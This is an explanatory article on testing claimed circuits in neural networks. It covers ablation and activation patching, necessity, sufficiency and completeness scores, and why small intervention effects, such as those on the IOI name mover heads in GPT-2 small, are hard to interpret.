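# Weak intervention effects as a test of circuits found in neural networks

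## What a circuit is and how interventions test it

Three attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, write the correct answer to a simple sentence-completion task. But when researchers removed all three, the model's margin for that answer barely fell.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers often claim that a small subset of these parts, called a circuit, produces a particular behaviour. They test the claim with interventions, in which they remove or swap the activity of those parts while the network runs and measure how much the behaviour changes. A large change usually counts as evidence for the circuit, but a small change is harder to interpret. The circuit may be wrong, it may be right but the network has other ways to reach the same answer, or the test may be poor.

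### Components and the residual stream

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture used in most current language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Most circuit research describes the steps in between in terms set out by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector opens a running total called the residual stream. There is one such stream for each position in the text. Every layer of the model then contributes through two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head puts more or less weight on each earlier token (it "attends" to them) and copies something from those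 positions to the current one. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Both kinds read from the residual stream and add their output back into it, so that at any depth

stream after layer L = token vector + outputs of all heads and MLPs in layers up to L.

The stream does no processing. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by a fixed matrix to get the logits. A rescaling step called layer norm complicates the sum slightly, but for a fixed input it does little more than reweight the contributions (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

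This additive design has two consequences for experiments that remove a component. Every later component can read the removed component's output from the stream, so removing it can change what the later ones do. The final answer is also a sum of many contributions, some of which have opposite effects.

Researchers can also draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, together with the input and the output. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output, and a path is a chain of edges from input to output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that an intervention can target nodes, edges or paths. Replacing a node's output changes what all later components receive from it, whereas replacing the activity on one edge changes what only one of them receives. Intervening on paths is more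 precise still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

### Circuits and how researchers find them

A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes or edges that someone claims produces a given behaviour. The rest of the network is the circuit's complement. The behaviour is normally narrow and is defined in practice by a set of prompts that call for it, so evidence from those prompts does not extend to the model's behaviour elsewhere. The claim does not usually include that the circuit is the smallest subset that would produce the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. Under this definition, what counts as a circuit depends partly on how one draws the graph,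 selects the edges and scores the result.

Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand. They chose a behaviour, a dataset and a score, decided how finely to divide the network, and then intervened on one part at a time to remove those that did not matter. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the removal step with an algorithm called ACDC. It works back from the output towards the input, testing what happens when each edge is removed. If removing an edge moves the output distribution away from the full model's by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves that edge out permanently. On a task where GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

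ACDC has to run the model once for every edge, so later methods estimate the effects instead. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. EAP multiplies the change that an intervention would make to an edge's activity by the gradient of the score with respect to that activity. Two forward runs and one backward pass give estimates for all edges at once. Other methods learn a mask by giving each edge an adjustable weight, then training to push as many weights as possible towards zero while keeping the output close to the full model's. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes both kinds of method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries in a public competition built on MIB did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered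 out components whose contribution was unstable.

These automated methods keep a part if intervening on it changes the output, or if they estimate that it would. They are therefore prone to miss the same parts that show weak effects when tested.

### Ablation and patching on one pair of prompts

The task in the opening example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt is "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

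An ablation replaces a component's activity during a run so that the component no longer carries information about the input. The replacement may be zeros, an average over many prompts, or the component's activity on another prompt. The last of these is called activation patching. The original prompt is the clean input, and the other is the corrupted input, which keeps the same structure but no longer calls for the behaviour. An example of a corrupted input is "Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", where no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one name as the answer. The two prompts should also line up token for token.

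To test a single head, say head 9 in layer 9 (written 9.9, counting from zero), by noising, a researcher would:

1. run the model on the corrupted prompt and store what head 9.9 writes at the last position;
2. run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John";
3. run the clean prompt again, but replace the head's output at the last position with the stored one and let all later components recompute;
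4. compare the new logit difference with the one from step 2.

In denoising, the researcher instead stores the head's activity on the clean prompt, inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt, and measures how much of the preference for "Mary" appears.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that noising tests whether the activity is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. They warn that the two tests are not symmetric, and illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean activity already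 includes what the head supplied. Denoising the head alone has no effect, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". An early component can therefore be essential even if denoising it has no effect.

The corrupted prompt also determines what a patch can detect. If it reads "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the names and their places stay the same and only the roles change. Patching then detects components that track which name is the indirect object. Changing all the names lets patching detect a wider range of components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend wide variation for confirming a circuit and narrow variation for exploring. With either choice, a component that behaves identically on both prompts will show no effect, however much the model depends on it. One example would be a component that makes any name likely after "gave a drink to".

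Testing a whole circuit also requires choosing whether to patch the circuit or its complement. Miller and colleagues describe four combinations of choices and the outcome each should produce if the circuit claim is right.

| Model runs on | Activity patched in | Parts patched | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Corrupted | Circuit | Behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted input | Clean | Circuit | Behaviour returns |
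| Clean input | Corrupted | Complement | Behaviour survives |
| Corrupted input | Clean | Complement | Behaviour stays absent |

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. It is commonly measured by running the model on a clean input and patching the complement, which is everything outside the circuit. Another method runs the model on a corrupted input and patches clean activity into the circuit, but Miller and colleagues point out that the clean signal can then also travel through edges outside the circuit. Patching every edge in the complement prevents this.

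A circuit can be faithful even when removing it has little effect. If a network contains two parallel mechanisms, each enough for the behaviour, either one will look perfectly faithful when it runs alone, but removing just one will change almost nothing.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The circuit has since become the most studied in any language model and is the running example here. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, the model's mean logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

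The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards with path patching, a form of patching that confines the change to chosen routes. They replaced one head's output with its output on a three-name prompt, held the other heads at their clean values, and let the change reach only the logits. This isolates the head's direct effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. They then looked for earlier heads that influence these three, and repeated the search back towards the input. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

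| Group | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
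| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names too, but lower the logit of what they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone, then take over much of their role |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the second clause, John. Together, the groups carry out a procedure that a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Some labels are less certain than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurrier attention patterns than the rest of their groups. The eight backup heads behave in several different ways, and the researchers chose them using a cut-off on effect size that they admit is arbitrary.

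The evidence for the name movers is much stronger. On IOI prompts, they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These are the three heads from the opening puzzle, and ablating them together lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

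The circuit as a whole did well on faithfulness. Ablating the heads outside it reduced the logit difference by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. However, Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs, so much of the model outside the circuit was still running normally during the measurement.

### The size of an effect

A logit difference can be converted into odds. At a difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35. The measure suits transformers because components add their outputs together. A head that writes one extra unit in favour of "Mary" raises the logit difference by about one, whatever the other heads have contributed. Its effect on the probability of "Mary", however, depends on what that probability was before. A component that raises the logits of both names equally does not change the difference.

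Raw differences are hard to compare between models and tasks, so researchers usually express an effect as a share of the intact model's value:

share lost = (intact logit difference − logit difference after the intervention) ÷ intact logit difference.

Barez and colleagues call this quantity, computed from averages over the prompts, the necessity score. In another experiment on the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with those heads' output on altered prompts. The logit difference was 3.55 in the intact model. It fell to 2.45, a loss of 31%, when the altered prompts had random names in the same positions. When the altered prompts instead swapped the positions of the first two names, it fell to −0.99, a loss of 128%, which means the model now favoured the wrong name. The score can also be negative, as when removing a negative name mover's direct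 contribution raises the logit difference.

Denoising needs a different denominator, because its starting point is the corrupted run:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a logit difference for the same pair of names. If the clean and corrupted values lie close together, the denominator approaches zero and the share can take almost any value.

### What "weak" can mean

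An effect is weak only relative to some baseline, which is not always stated in papers. The usual baseline is the intact behaviour. A 5% loss is weak by that standard, but many components that contribute to the behaviour also have weak effects. To check for superfluous heads, Wang and colleagues removed each of the 26 heads from the circuit, often after first removing related heads. Each removal changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, though for some heads the change was small. When dozens of components share a task, we should expect their individual contributions to be small.

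The name mover result is also odd because the effect is much weaker than predicted. Path patching had shown that these heads make the largest positive direct contributions to the logit difference, so removing all three should have reduced it by much more than 5%. The same loss would not be surprising for a head with a minor role in the proposed circuit. But the prediction itself can be wrong. When Syed and colleagues compared EAP's gradient estimates with real patching effects in a small model, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27) and, by their reading, overstated effects by about a factor of two. An edge therefore does not fail a test just because its effect is smaller than its gradient estimate.

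Finally, an effect can be weak compared with a control, which is the same intervention applied to parts that nobody has assigned to the circuit. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines of this sort among the field's persistent problems. Without one, a reader can learn little about the circuit in particular from a percentage. A loss of 5% would be informative if removing three arbitrary heads from the same layers typically caused a loss of 0.5%, but even a loss of 30% would be uninformative if removing arbitrary heads caused just as large a loss.

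## Turning a circuit claim into a prediction that can fail

A researcher who calls a circuit "responsible" for a behaviour may mean that the model needs the circuit (necessity), that the circuit is enough on its own (sufficiency), that it leaves out nothing important (completeness) or that it contains nothing superfluous (minimality). Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. The 5% loss after ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers is evidence that the model does not need those heads, but it does not show that they play no part in the intact model's answer.

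### What each claim requires

Wang and colleagues expressed their criteria as comparisons between mean logit differences. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(M) is the full model's mean logit difference over the task's prompts, and F(C) is the mean after ablating everything outside the circuit. For a set of parts K, F(M \ K) is the mean after ablating only K, and F(C \ K) is the mean after ablating both K and everything outside the circuit.

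Necessity requires F(M \ C) to be close to the score of a model that cannot do the task, which for a logit difference is about zero. Sufficiency requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, and this is the usual measure of faithfulness. Completeness is more demanding:

for every subset K of C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.

The circuit has to match the full model, and keep matching it after a researcher removes the same parts from both. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model contains two parallel circuits, C1 and C2, and a researcher has found only C1. If the researcher removes all of C1 from both, the circuit has nothing left, while the model can still do the task using C2. This large difference shows that C1 is incomplete, even though it is faithful.

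If K is empty, the condition reduces to the simpler claim of sufficiency. If K is the whole circuit, the condition tests necessity by comparing the model without the circuit to a fully ablated model. A weak effect from ablating the entire circuit is therefore enough to show that the circuit is incomplete, provided that ablating everything destroys the behaviour.

Testing every subset is rarely possible. The IOI circuit has 26 heads and about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. A greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to maximize the difference, found sets with differences of up to 3.09, against an intact logit difference of 3.56. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them. The circuit therefore passes the sufficiency test but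 fails the completeness test for some removals.

They also built a naive circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its score differed from the model's by 0.1, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46, so the naive circuit would look better on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

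Minimality applies to each part v of the circuit:

for some subset K of C that does not contain v, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The choice of K matters here too. If a circuit consists of C1 and C2, removing a part of C1 changes nothing while C2 still works, but destroys the behaviour once C2 is gone. A part can therefore belong in a minimal circuit even if removing it alone has no effect.

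Papers do not use these names consistently, so a reader needs the formula to tell which claim a score supports. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a testbed for interpretability methods, uses "completeness" for the share of the target word's probability that remains after ablating the circuit. That measures necessity in the terms used here, and lower is better. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how the language model Pythia-1b chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They measured sufficiency by replacing the circuit's activity with its activity from the other sentence and checking how far the verb preference shifted to match. They chose this measure over faithfulness because a circuit's complement is hard to define, especially for a single component.

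### What a weak effect means in each test

The four tests that combine clean or corrupted input with circuit or complement bear on different claims.

| Model runs on | Patch | Predicted result | A weak effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Corrupted activity into the circuit | Destroys performance | Counts against necessity |
| Corrupted input | Clean activity into the circuit | Restores performance | Counts against sufficiency |
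| Clean input | Corrupted activity into the complement | Maintains performance | Fits sufficiency |
| Corrupted input | Clean activity into the complement | Maintains failure | Fits necessity |

If a circuit claim is correct, patching everything outside the circuit should have only a weak effect. A weak effect is poor evidence on its own, because a patch that removes hardly any information will also have a weak effect. To rule this out, the researcher can apply the same kind of patch to the whole network and check that the behaviour disappears.

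The first and last tests both check whether the circuit is necessary, but they can give different results. In the first, the complement recomputes after the circuit loses its clean activity, so later components can respond to the loss. The last test prevents this response by holding the complement at its clean values.

Many early studies tested only whether a circuit was sufficient. Miller and colleagues summarise the methods of seven works. Four ablated everything outside the circuit on clean input, and three patched clean activity into the circuit on corrupted input. Miller and colleagues list none of the seven as evaluating its circuit by destroying it.

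*Sparse Transformer* reports scores for both sufficiency and necessity on 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. A median of 12 neurons was enough for a faithfulness of 0.95, and 15 of the prompts needed no more than 50. For some prompts, however, ablating the small circuit left much of the target word's probability intact. These circuits were sufficient but not necessary, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, tests necessity separately because its discovery method selects only for sufficiency. It compares the damage from ablating the highest-ranked edges with the damage from ablating random sets of the same size.

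A strong effect in the first test can also mislead, because the circuit may contain parts needed for almost everything the model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. In one set of circuits, made up of attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. These circuits were therefore hardly specific to their tasks, though they may have been necessary for them.

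### Fixing the expected effect before the run

The prediction "ablating the circuit will hurt performance" fits a loss of 5% or 95%. For the prediction to be able to fail, a researcher has to write down before the test the prompts, the intervention, the score and the results that would count against the claim.

A good first step is to measure how large the effect could be. Yao and colleagues proposed a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They searched for it within a wider scope made up of that head and most of the MLPs before and after it at the relevant word positions. Ablating the scope removed 83% of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating the circuit removed 78%, or about 94% of the effect available within the scope. If ablating the scope had removed only 40%, a 38% loss from ablating the circuit would have looked weak, even though it was nearly all of the available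 effect.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, build this reference point into their scores. They call their measure of necessity "kill":

kill = (intact − circuit patched) ÷ (intact − all candidates patched)

faithfulness = (complement patched − all candidates patched) ÷ (intact − all candidates patched)

Each term is a mean logit difference, and the candidates are all the parts that could have entered the circuit. Suppose the intact value is 3.5, patching every candidate leaves 0.5, and patching the circuit leaves 0.8. The raw loss is 2.7 ÷ 3.5, or 77%, but kill is 2.7 ÷ 3.0, or 0.9. The circuit does not account for the remaining tenth of the effect of patching every candidate.

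The prediction also needs a lower reference point, the damage that ablating a wrong circuit would cause. Li and Subramani measure this with a random control set that has the same number of heads and MLPs as the circuit. Their necessity score is the accuracy after ablating the control, minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact accuracy. A score of zero means that ablating the circuit did no more harm than ablating the control.

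The researcher then uses judgement to set a passing threshold between the two reference points. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, count a circuit as sufficient if it keeps more than 90% of the full model's accuracy. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and need calibration against data. Even an arbitrary threshold is useful if the researcher sets it before running the test, because the result cannot influence the choice.

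The predicted sufficiency score needs an upper limit too. A circuit can score above 1 if the parts outside it suppress the behaviour on balance, and a score of 1.4 is as far from the full model as a score of 0.6. A predicted range such as 0.9 to 1.1 would exclude both.

For the name movers, a researcher might have predicted that ablating all three would remove at least half of the logit difference, and decided in advance that a loss below 10% would count against their necessity. The observed loss was 5%, so the prediction failed. Backup heads may explain the failure, but that explanation is a new claim and needs its own prediction, because otherwise almost any weak result could be explained away. For example, the researcher could predict a much larger loss when the name movers and the backups are ablated together.

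### Why discovery cannot also serve as validation

ACDC drops an edge when removing it barely changes the output. If a researcher then ablates all the dropped edges on the same prompts and finds little change, the result mostly confirms that the algorithm worked as designed. Uddin and colleagues call this validation circularity and list it among the limitations of their own method.

Reusing the discovery prompts also inflates the expected effect size. When a method ranks thousands of edges, some reach the top partly because of quirks in those prompts, and their measured effects will tend to shrink on new prompts. Even a correct circuit may then seem to have a weak effect because the prediction was too high.

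Evaluating a circuit on held-out prompts, which were not used to find it, reduces this problem. Yao and colleagues used 400 sentence pairs to find candidate parts and 192 different pairs to evaluate the circuit. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts for discovery and 200 for evaluation.

Testing a circuit on new prompts does not help if the evaluation repeats the intervention that the discovery method optimised. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two methods on held-out prompts across 15 combinations of model and task. MAttr learns by patching everything outside the circuit, while their own method, JuntaLearner, learns by patching the circuit. MAttr had the higher faithfulness in eight combinations, but JuntaLearner had the higher kill score in twelve. The researchers attribute these differences to each method's training objective. Ablating the circuit is therefore a harder test for a circuit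 that was chosen for its sufficiency.

Testing a circuit on held-out prompts from the same template also gives little evidence of how widely the claim applies. Yao and colleagues found their circuit with prompts like "The key to the cabinet", then tested it on other constructions. Necessity was 86% and 76% for two kinds of sentence with a relative clause, 67% for sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and 73% for 80 natural examples from Wikipedia. But the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb.

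Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that such failures are common. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example IOI prompts with three people instead of two, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They tested each circuit on held-out prompts from another variant of the same task, counting a shortfall only if it exceeded the noise in the scores. Of the 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one circuit transferred in 86, and neither transferred in 7.

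Faithfulness can drop enough on other prompts to make a sound circuit look wrong. In one task, the prompt states which object is in each box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. A circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A circuit claim should therefore specify the prompts it covers, and a weak effect on other prompts counts only against a broader claim.

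High faithfulness on held-out prompts does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues ran circuit discovery on a mix of addition problems and the box task, and found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found for each task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task, so the joint circuit appears to combine two mechanisms.

### The scores published circuits reach

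Published scores measure different things, so they don't provide a ready-made standard for what counts as weak. One recent set comes from Mamba, a state-space model, which carries a fixed-size state along the text instead of using attention heads. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) treated groups of activation dimensions as circuits. They chose some groups with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activity using a small number of features, and others with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from activity.

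| Circuit | Necessity | Sufficiency | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 small (Wang and colleagues) | Not given | 87% | Logit difference kept after ablating the other heads |
| Verb agreement in Pythia-1b (Yao and colleagues) | 78% | 83% | Verb preference lost after ablation; shift towards the other verb after a swap |
| Modular arithmetic (Uddin and colleagues) | Not given | 91% | Share of the full model's accuracy kept |
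| 15 model and task combinations (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.61 | Averages over many circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits |
| Mamba, autoencoder-based (Sunku Mohan and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.58 | No formula given with the scores |
| Mamba, probe-based (Sunku Mohan and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.42 | No formula given with the scores |

Sunku Mohan and colleagues set the activity of the Mamba circuit to zero in one experiment, and in another copied it from a reference input into a test input. They conclude from the low sufficiency scores that no single circuit is enough and that Mamba's behaviour depends on several working together. That may be right, but they give no formula for the score, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.58 is a share of accuracy, of probability or of something else. The 0.58 also cannot be compared with the 83% for verb agreement, where the rest of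 the model kept running during the swap.

Even a clearly defined score depends on how much of the network the researcher leaves intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the same circuits in two ways, once keeping only the selected edges and once keeping every outgoing edge of any component with a selected edge. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The widest generalisation is in the November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues, who write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of "behavioural variance". They give no source for the range and do not define the term. Variance usually refers to how much results differ from prompt to prompt, whereas their own necessity and sufficiency scores are shares of average performance. A circuit that produced half of the model's logit difference on every prompt would track all of the variation, with a squared correlation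 of 1, but its sufficiency score would be only 0.5. If intervening on a circuit removes 55% of the logit difference, a researcher therefore cannot call the effect weak because it falls below 60%. The ceiling and the control from the same experiment are better guides.

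## Choosing the replacement value, the units and the score

Whether an ablation has a strong or a weak effect depends partly on how the researcher carries it out. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind every such test:

1. Granularity: whether to divide the network into layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons or learned features.
2. Component type: whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths.
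3. Replacement value: whether to put in zeros, noise, an average or activity from another prompt.
4. Token positions: whether to ablate at every position in the text or only at some.
5. Direction: whether to destroy the behaviour on a clean input or restore it on a corrupted one.
6. Set: whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement.

In a comparison of seven published studies, no two had made the same six choices. The choices of direction and set determine whether a test bears on necessity or sufficiency. The other four can change the result even when the claim being tested stays the same.

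The size of the ablated unit can change the measured effect. Ablating a large unit that does several jobs can overstate the role of the few neurons a claim is about, while a small unit may contribute too little to notice. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while it completed facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Patching one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, but patching five adjacent layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the separate effects.

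### What each replacement value removes

| Replacement | Removes | Leaves in place | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything the component writes | Nothing | Overstates the effect if later parts rely on the component's constant output |
| Noise added to the embeddings of key words | Some of the information in those words | The other words, and traces of the key words | Weak noise understates effects; strong noise disrupts other computation |
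| Mean over a set of prompts | What varies across the set | What the whole set shares | Understates the role of constant output |
| Activity from another prompt | What differs between the two prompts | What the two prompts share | Understates shared functions; overstates the effect if the new activity favours another answer |
| Optimal constant | What varies from prompt to prompt | Whatever one well-chosen constant can supply | Gives the smallest effect of any replacement that ignores the input |

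Later layers were never trained to treat zero as "no information". Li and Subramani note that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and they checked their main results by re-running the experiments with averages. Zero ablation can also make the wrong parts score well. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to low-resource languages, compared a circuit of attention heads with control sets. On several languages, Llama-3B kept more of its accuracy when the researchers zeroed everything outside one control set than when they zeroed everything outside the circuit. But zeroing that control set did much less damage than zeroing the circuit. The researchers suggest that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing removed heads that were interfering with the task.

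The result of adding noise depends on how strong the noise is. Heimersheim and Nanda report that if the noise is only slightly weaker than in the study that introduced the method, the model can still complete the sentence correctly. Little then remains to restore, so every component looks weak. Strong noise pushes activity outside its natural range, and Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in the IOI task. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" preserved this pattern but exchanged the two names' roles. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the clean activity of the S-inhibition heads then brought back 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after the word swap, so the heads look fully sufficient only in the swap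 test.

A mean activation depends on the prompts it is averaged over. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so a mean over IOI prompts still contains whatever signals that a name should come next. Ablating with this mean tests how the model chooses between names. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the test should also cover the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all. A mean over ordinary text should also work, since most of it does not call for a name.

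Activity from a single other prompt, which many papers call resample ablation, removes even less if the two prompts are similar. When Zhang and Nanda searched for the name movers by changing the second "John" in the prompt, patching single heads missed most of them. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every combination of method and score detected all three. A researcher who had changed only the second "John" might have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

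The other prompt can also supply a wrong answer. In one task that Miller and colleagues re-tested, the model Pythia-2.8B has to identify an athlete's sport as football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole network leaves accuracy at about 33%, the level expected from guessing. Patching the whole network with activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gives 0%, because the network then gives the other athlete's sport. The proposed circuit also scored 0% when they patched its complement this way, but did far better under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the original claim, which was only about where the model recalls the fact.

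Patching is sometimes the more lenient test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments patching made it much easier to get good scores than mean ablation did, but the resulting circuits were less complete. A circuit can leave out a part whose activity is the same on both prompts, because the patch supplies that activity.

### The smallest possible effect

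Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing gives later components misleading information, either by making the input look like a different one or by contradicting information elsewhere in the network. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model depends on the component.

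To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's activity with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's output and the intact model's output.

No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the constant a*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is a mixture of their average losses, none of which is lower than the loss at a*. Any additional loss from using zeros, a mean or the value from a randomly drawn prompt must therefore come from spoofing.

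On the IOI task this additional loss was large. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small, the optimal effect was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under patching from a random IOI prompt, 33.0% of that under mean ablation, and 88.9% of that under patching from a matched prompt with three unrelated names. A matched prompt changes only the names, which limits the conflict with the rest of the network, but Li and Janson call this only a partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the input and may reveal some of its information.

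Optimal ablation replaces components with the constants that minimize loss. This makes a necessity test conservative, since a component that still shows a large effect is very likely to matter, but it makes a sufficiency test generous. Among IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the best one under optimal ablation had 88% less loss than the best one under random patching. ACDC and EAP cannot use the method directly because it needs training and the best constants change with the circuit.

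### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to say which replacement value gives the right answer. Miller and colleagues therefore used a tiny transformer called X-Proportion, whose weights a compiler produced from a written program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

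The model has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the first MLP and the second attention head. One edge runs directly from the input to that head. The model uses this edge only for the position of each character, which doesn't depend on the text. Patching the edge with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, while zeroing it removes the position information and breaks the computation.

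So the correct circuit includes the edge under zero ablation and excludes it under patching. When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other discovery methods on this model, they used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. But all three methods relied on patching or on estimates of it, and none fully recovered the zero-ablation circuit. Miller and colleagues instead scored the methods against the patching circuit and adapted two of them to work on edges rather than nodes. All three then recovered the patching circuit perfectly.

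In X-Proportion, an extreme case of weak effects, an edge that the program needs can have an effect of exactly zero. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task, and the researcher has to decide this before choosing a replacement value.

### The IOI circuit under other settings

Wang and colleagues obtained their figure of 87% for the IOI circuit by replacing the activity of heads outside it with mean activity over prompts with three unrelated names. A head in the circuit kept its activity only at the token positions where they claimed it had a role. Miller and colleagues changed these settings one at a time.

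Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. With edges and specified token positions, the median was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This setting most closely matches the claim by Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit in terms of edges. Ablating nodes leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including connections that the claim leaves out, some of which presumably weaken the preference for the right name.

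Patching from individual prompts gave lower scores than patching with means, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes, not for edges. Treating all token positions alike also lowered the score. The circuit scored higher when more prompts went into the mean, probably because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names, which can push the model towards a wrong answer.

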